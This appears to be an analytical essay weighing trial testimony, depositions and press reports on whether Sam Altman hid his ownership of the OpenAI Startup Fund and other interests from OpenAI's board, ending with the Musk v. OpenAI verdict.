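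It also matters who answered D'Angelo's email and how quickly. If Altman replied the same day with a plain answer, he had not volunteered the information but did not hide it when asked. If the directors had to press for months, as Hagey's account suggests, his conduct was closer to concealment. The emails would be much better evidence than Toner's memory of them, but Heath quotes only her description.

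Her deposition deserves more weight than the podcast, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question a witness. An oath does less to prevent honest mistakes, and Toner was recalling a two-year-old exchange about a man she had helped to fire. The Times and Hagey agree with her, but they may not be independent confirmation, because their unnamed sources could include Toner herself or people she had talked to.

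D'Angelo is best placed to confirm or correct the story, since he was at the dinner and wrote the email. He was also the only one of the four who kept his seat when Altman returned, as Fortune noted. He could have accepted Toner's version and considered the matter minor, so his staying does not show that he disagreed with her. But Toner attributed the discovery to a man who was still on OpenAI's board and could have contradicted her, which would have been reckless if she were making it up.

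### Altman's explanation in court

Altman testified before a jury in Oakland on 12 May 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live coverage of the trial. He said he had held the general partner position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else on the team had held it.

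Until then, only OpenAI and its spokespeople had publicly denied that Altman had profited. Now he had denied it himself under oath, with Musk's lawyers ready to produce any record of a payment. He could still have been entitled to money he had not yet received, because venture funds often pay out profits many years after they invest. OpenAI's 2024 statement that he would not profit covers that possibility, but it was not made under oath.

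Toner testified that Altman had "a financial stake in the fund". In the passage Heath quotes, the only basis she gave for this was his ownership, and she may have assumed that he shared in the profits, as owners of venture funds usually do. Altman's testimony is better evidence on this point because he was much better placed to know the terms, though he had an obvious interest in the answer.

The tax explanation is compatible with what OpenAI told reporters in 2024, that using Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly. Haste could explain why OpenAI put the fund in a person's name at all, and tax could explain why it chose Altman over his colleagues. If Hagey is right that the directors heard the tax reason in 2023, Altman did not make it up for the trial. But the directors heard one reason first and another later, and could easily have concluded that the story was changing.

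The Decoder reported that Ian Hathaway was already helping to manage the fund in 2021. If he could take over in 2024 without causing a tax problem, the tax explanation may not account for why he did not hold the position from the beginning. But he may have arrived after the lawyers had drawn up the papers, or OpenAI may have had to change the fund's structure before he could take over. In the testimony that Lopatto and Field report, Altman compared himself only with other executives, and he did not say which tax he meant or who would have had to pay it.

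Neither speed nor tax explains why the directors did not know that Altman owned the fund, since he could have explained either reason to them in a sentence. But an innocent reason for owning it makes carelessness more plausible than a plan to deceive.

Altman told the jury that he felt badly about "the misunderstandings" with the former board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that, under cross-examination, he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Neither outlet reported him saying that he had told the directors about the fund. His denial that he lied to them is compatible with Toner's narrower statement that he had not informed them.

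### Whether Altman counted as independent

On the podcast, Toner seemed to accuse Altman of constantly saying two things, that he was independent and that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. In her deposition, she used the second to define the first, calling him a "supposedly independent" director, "meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI". On that reading, it matters less that there is no public recording of Altman saying he has "no financial interest", because her complaint is that he presented himself to the board as independent in this sense.

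OpenAI's public statements had only implied that it counted its chief executive as an independent director, and her testimony also supports this. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*, a post on a minor website, quotes an unnamed witness who found it strange that Altman had this status "given his position as CEO". The witness was probably Toner, because the post also quotes her line about learning who owned the fund. It omits the words "as I understand it" from that line, and the site is a weak source for exact wording.

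If the witness was Toner, the remark weakens her complaint a little. Every director knew that Altman ran the company, so the label could not have misled them about his job. They had apparently let him keep it even though at least one of them thought it made no sense.

The directors also had reason to doubt that Altman met the looser test of having no financial interest, because he held an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator. He confirmed the stake at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The witness in Rude Vulture's post could not recall when the board was first told of the stake, but said OpenAI's website had mentioned it "for as long as I can remember". If so, the directors could have known about it for years.

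This creates a problem for Toner's use of the fund as her example. If an independent director is one with no financial interest in OpenAI, the Y Combinator stake already disqualified Altman, unless the board thought it too small or too indirect to count. The Startup Fund would have disqualified him only if it gave him a way to profit from OpenAI, and he has sworn that it never paid him. So OpenAI had disclosed the interest that most clearly contradicted his independence, and the fund he did not tell the directors about may not have affected his independence under their own definition.

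Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, also challenged Altman over his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Altman had said that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, and Molo faulted him for leaving out his indirect stake through Y Combinator. The answer was true of shares held in Altman's own name, but it gave the impression that he had nothing to gain if OpenAI became more valuable, and he could have corrected that by mentioning Y Combinator. However, a person trying to conceal the stake would hardly have left it on the company's website. The exchange is evidence that Altman could be incomplete about his interests when asked about money, but not evidence about what he told the board.

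As another example of what she saw as Altman's disregard for the board's independence, Toner testified that he wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate. Their objection was sound, because a director would find it awkward to vote against a chief executive who had given him that much. But Altman had told the directors about the plan beforehand and dropped it when they objected, so he showed poor judgment rather than secrecy.

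### Testimony about the wider pattern

McCauley's deposition does more than Toner's to support the accusation that Altman withheld information habitually, because it contains details that Toner left out of the interview. McCauley confirmed three incidents involving safety reviews as factors in the firing:

- Altman told the directors that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023.
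- He did not disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
- He wrongly said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need that review. McCauley said she had seen screenshots to that effect.

She also confirmed that the ChatGPT launch was a factor, along with Altman's slowness to add an AI safety expert to the board and his false claim that she wanted Toner to leave. Under oath, she contradicted his account of what she had said about Toner.

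The Startup Fund is not among these six incidents. The lawyer named each incident and McCauley agreed to it, so the fund may be missing because it mattered little to the decision or because the lawyer did not ask about it. Heath describes the list as "at least six" issues.

Fortune (2026) reported that jurors heard from both Toner and McCauley about the firing. Toner testified in a video of about an hour, describing a "pattern of behavior". Lopatto, who was covering the trial, likened her testimony to that of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati's evidence is useful because she was not a director but worked under Altman and saw how he dealt with his staff. The Mendocino Voice listed Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as the four witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them.

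Four such witnesses from OpenAI's leadership are hard to dismiss, but they did not form their views independently. Before the firing, Sutskever sent the outside directors a long memo about Altman's conduct, and he said in his deposition that Murati had supplied screenshots for it. Some of what the directors believed therefore came from Murati through Sutskever's memo. If she had misread an exchange, all four could have repeated the mistake. McCauley's account of her own conversation with Altman and Toner's account of her own experience on the board are more reliable.

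Sutskever changed sides within days of the firing. He testified that he did so because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", so his reversal does not show that he trusted Altman again. He also had a lot to lose if the company collapsed, since his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, according to Heath.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Altman's lawyers complained in a legal brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. That fairly describes part of the cross-examination. Lopatto and Field wrote that Molo spent more than ten minutes going through people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. The complaint is less fair to McCauley, who described particular incidents and in one case had seen documents.

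The testimony also weakened an important part of Altman's defense, the new board's endorsement of him. Altman said that before he returned, he wanted a new board that "would work with me". McCauley testified that Altman had already proposed Bret Taylor as a director before the firing, and that she doubted Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. As she remembered it, Taylor himself may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. If so, he was open about it, and he may still have judged Altman fairly. But an outside observer might have wanted someone who didn't already know Altman to be in charge of the review.

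### The verdict and the official inquiries

The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk had argued that Altman and Brockman betrayed the charity he gave $38 million in its early years. Because he lost on timing, the verdict did not settle whether that was true, whether Altman had been candid with the former board, or whether the directors knew who owned the fund. The fund's ownership came up at the trial only as part of the dispute over Altman's honesty and his outside investments.

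The trial drew official attention to those investments. Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. The week before he testified, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform asked him about OpenAI's policies for preventing conflicts of interest. On the day of his testimony, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's documents ahead of an expected share offering.

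The Star describes these inquiries as being about Altman's dealings in general, not about the Startup Fund. But like Toner's complaint, the House committee's request raises the issue of whether OpenAI can rely on its chief executive to report what he owns and controls. US rules also require a company that sells shares to the public to describe its recent transactions in which its executives had a material interest. If OpenAI's lawyers decided that the fund fell under those rules, OpenAI would have to describe Altman's interest in it, including any right he had to its profits.
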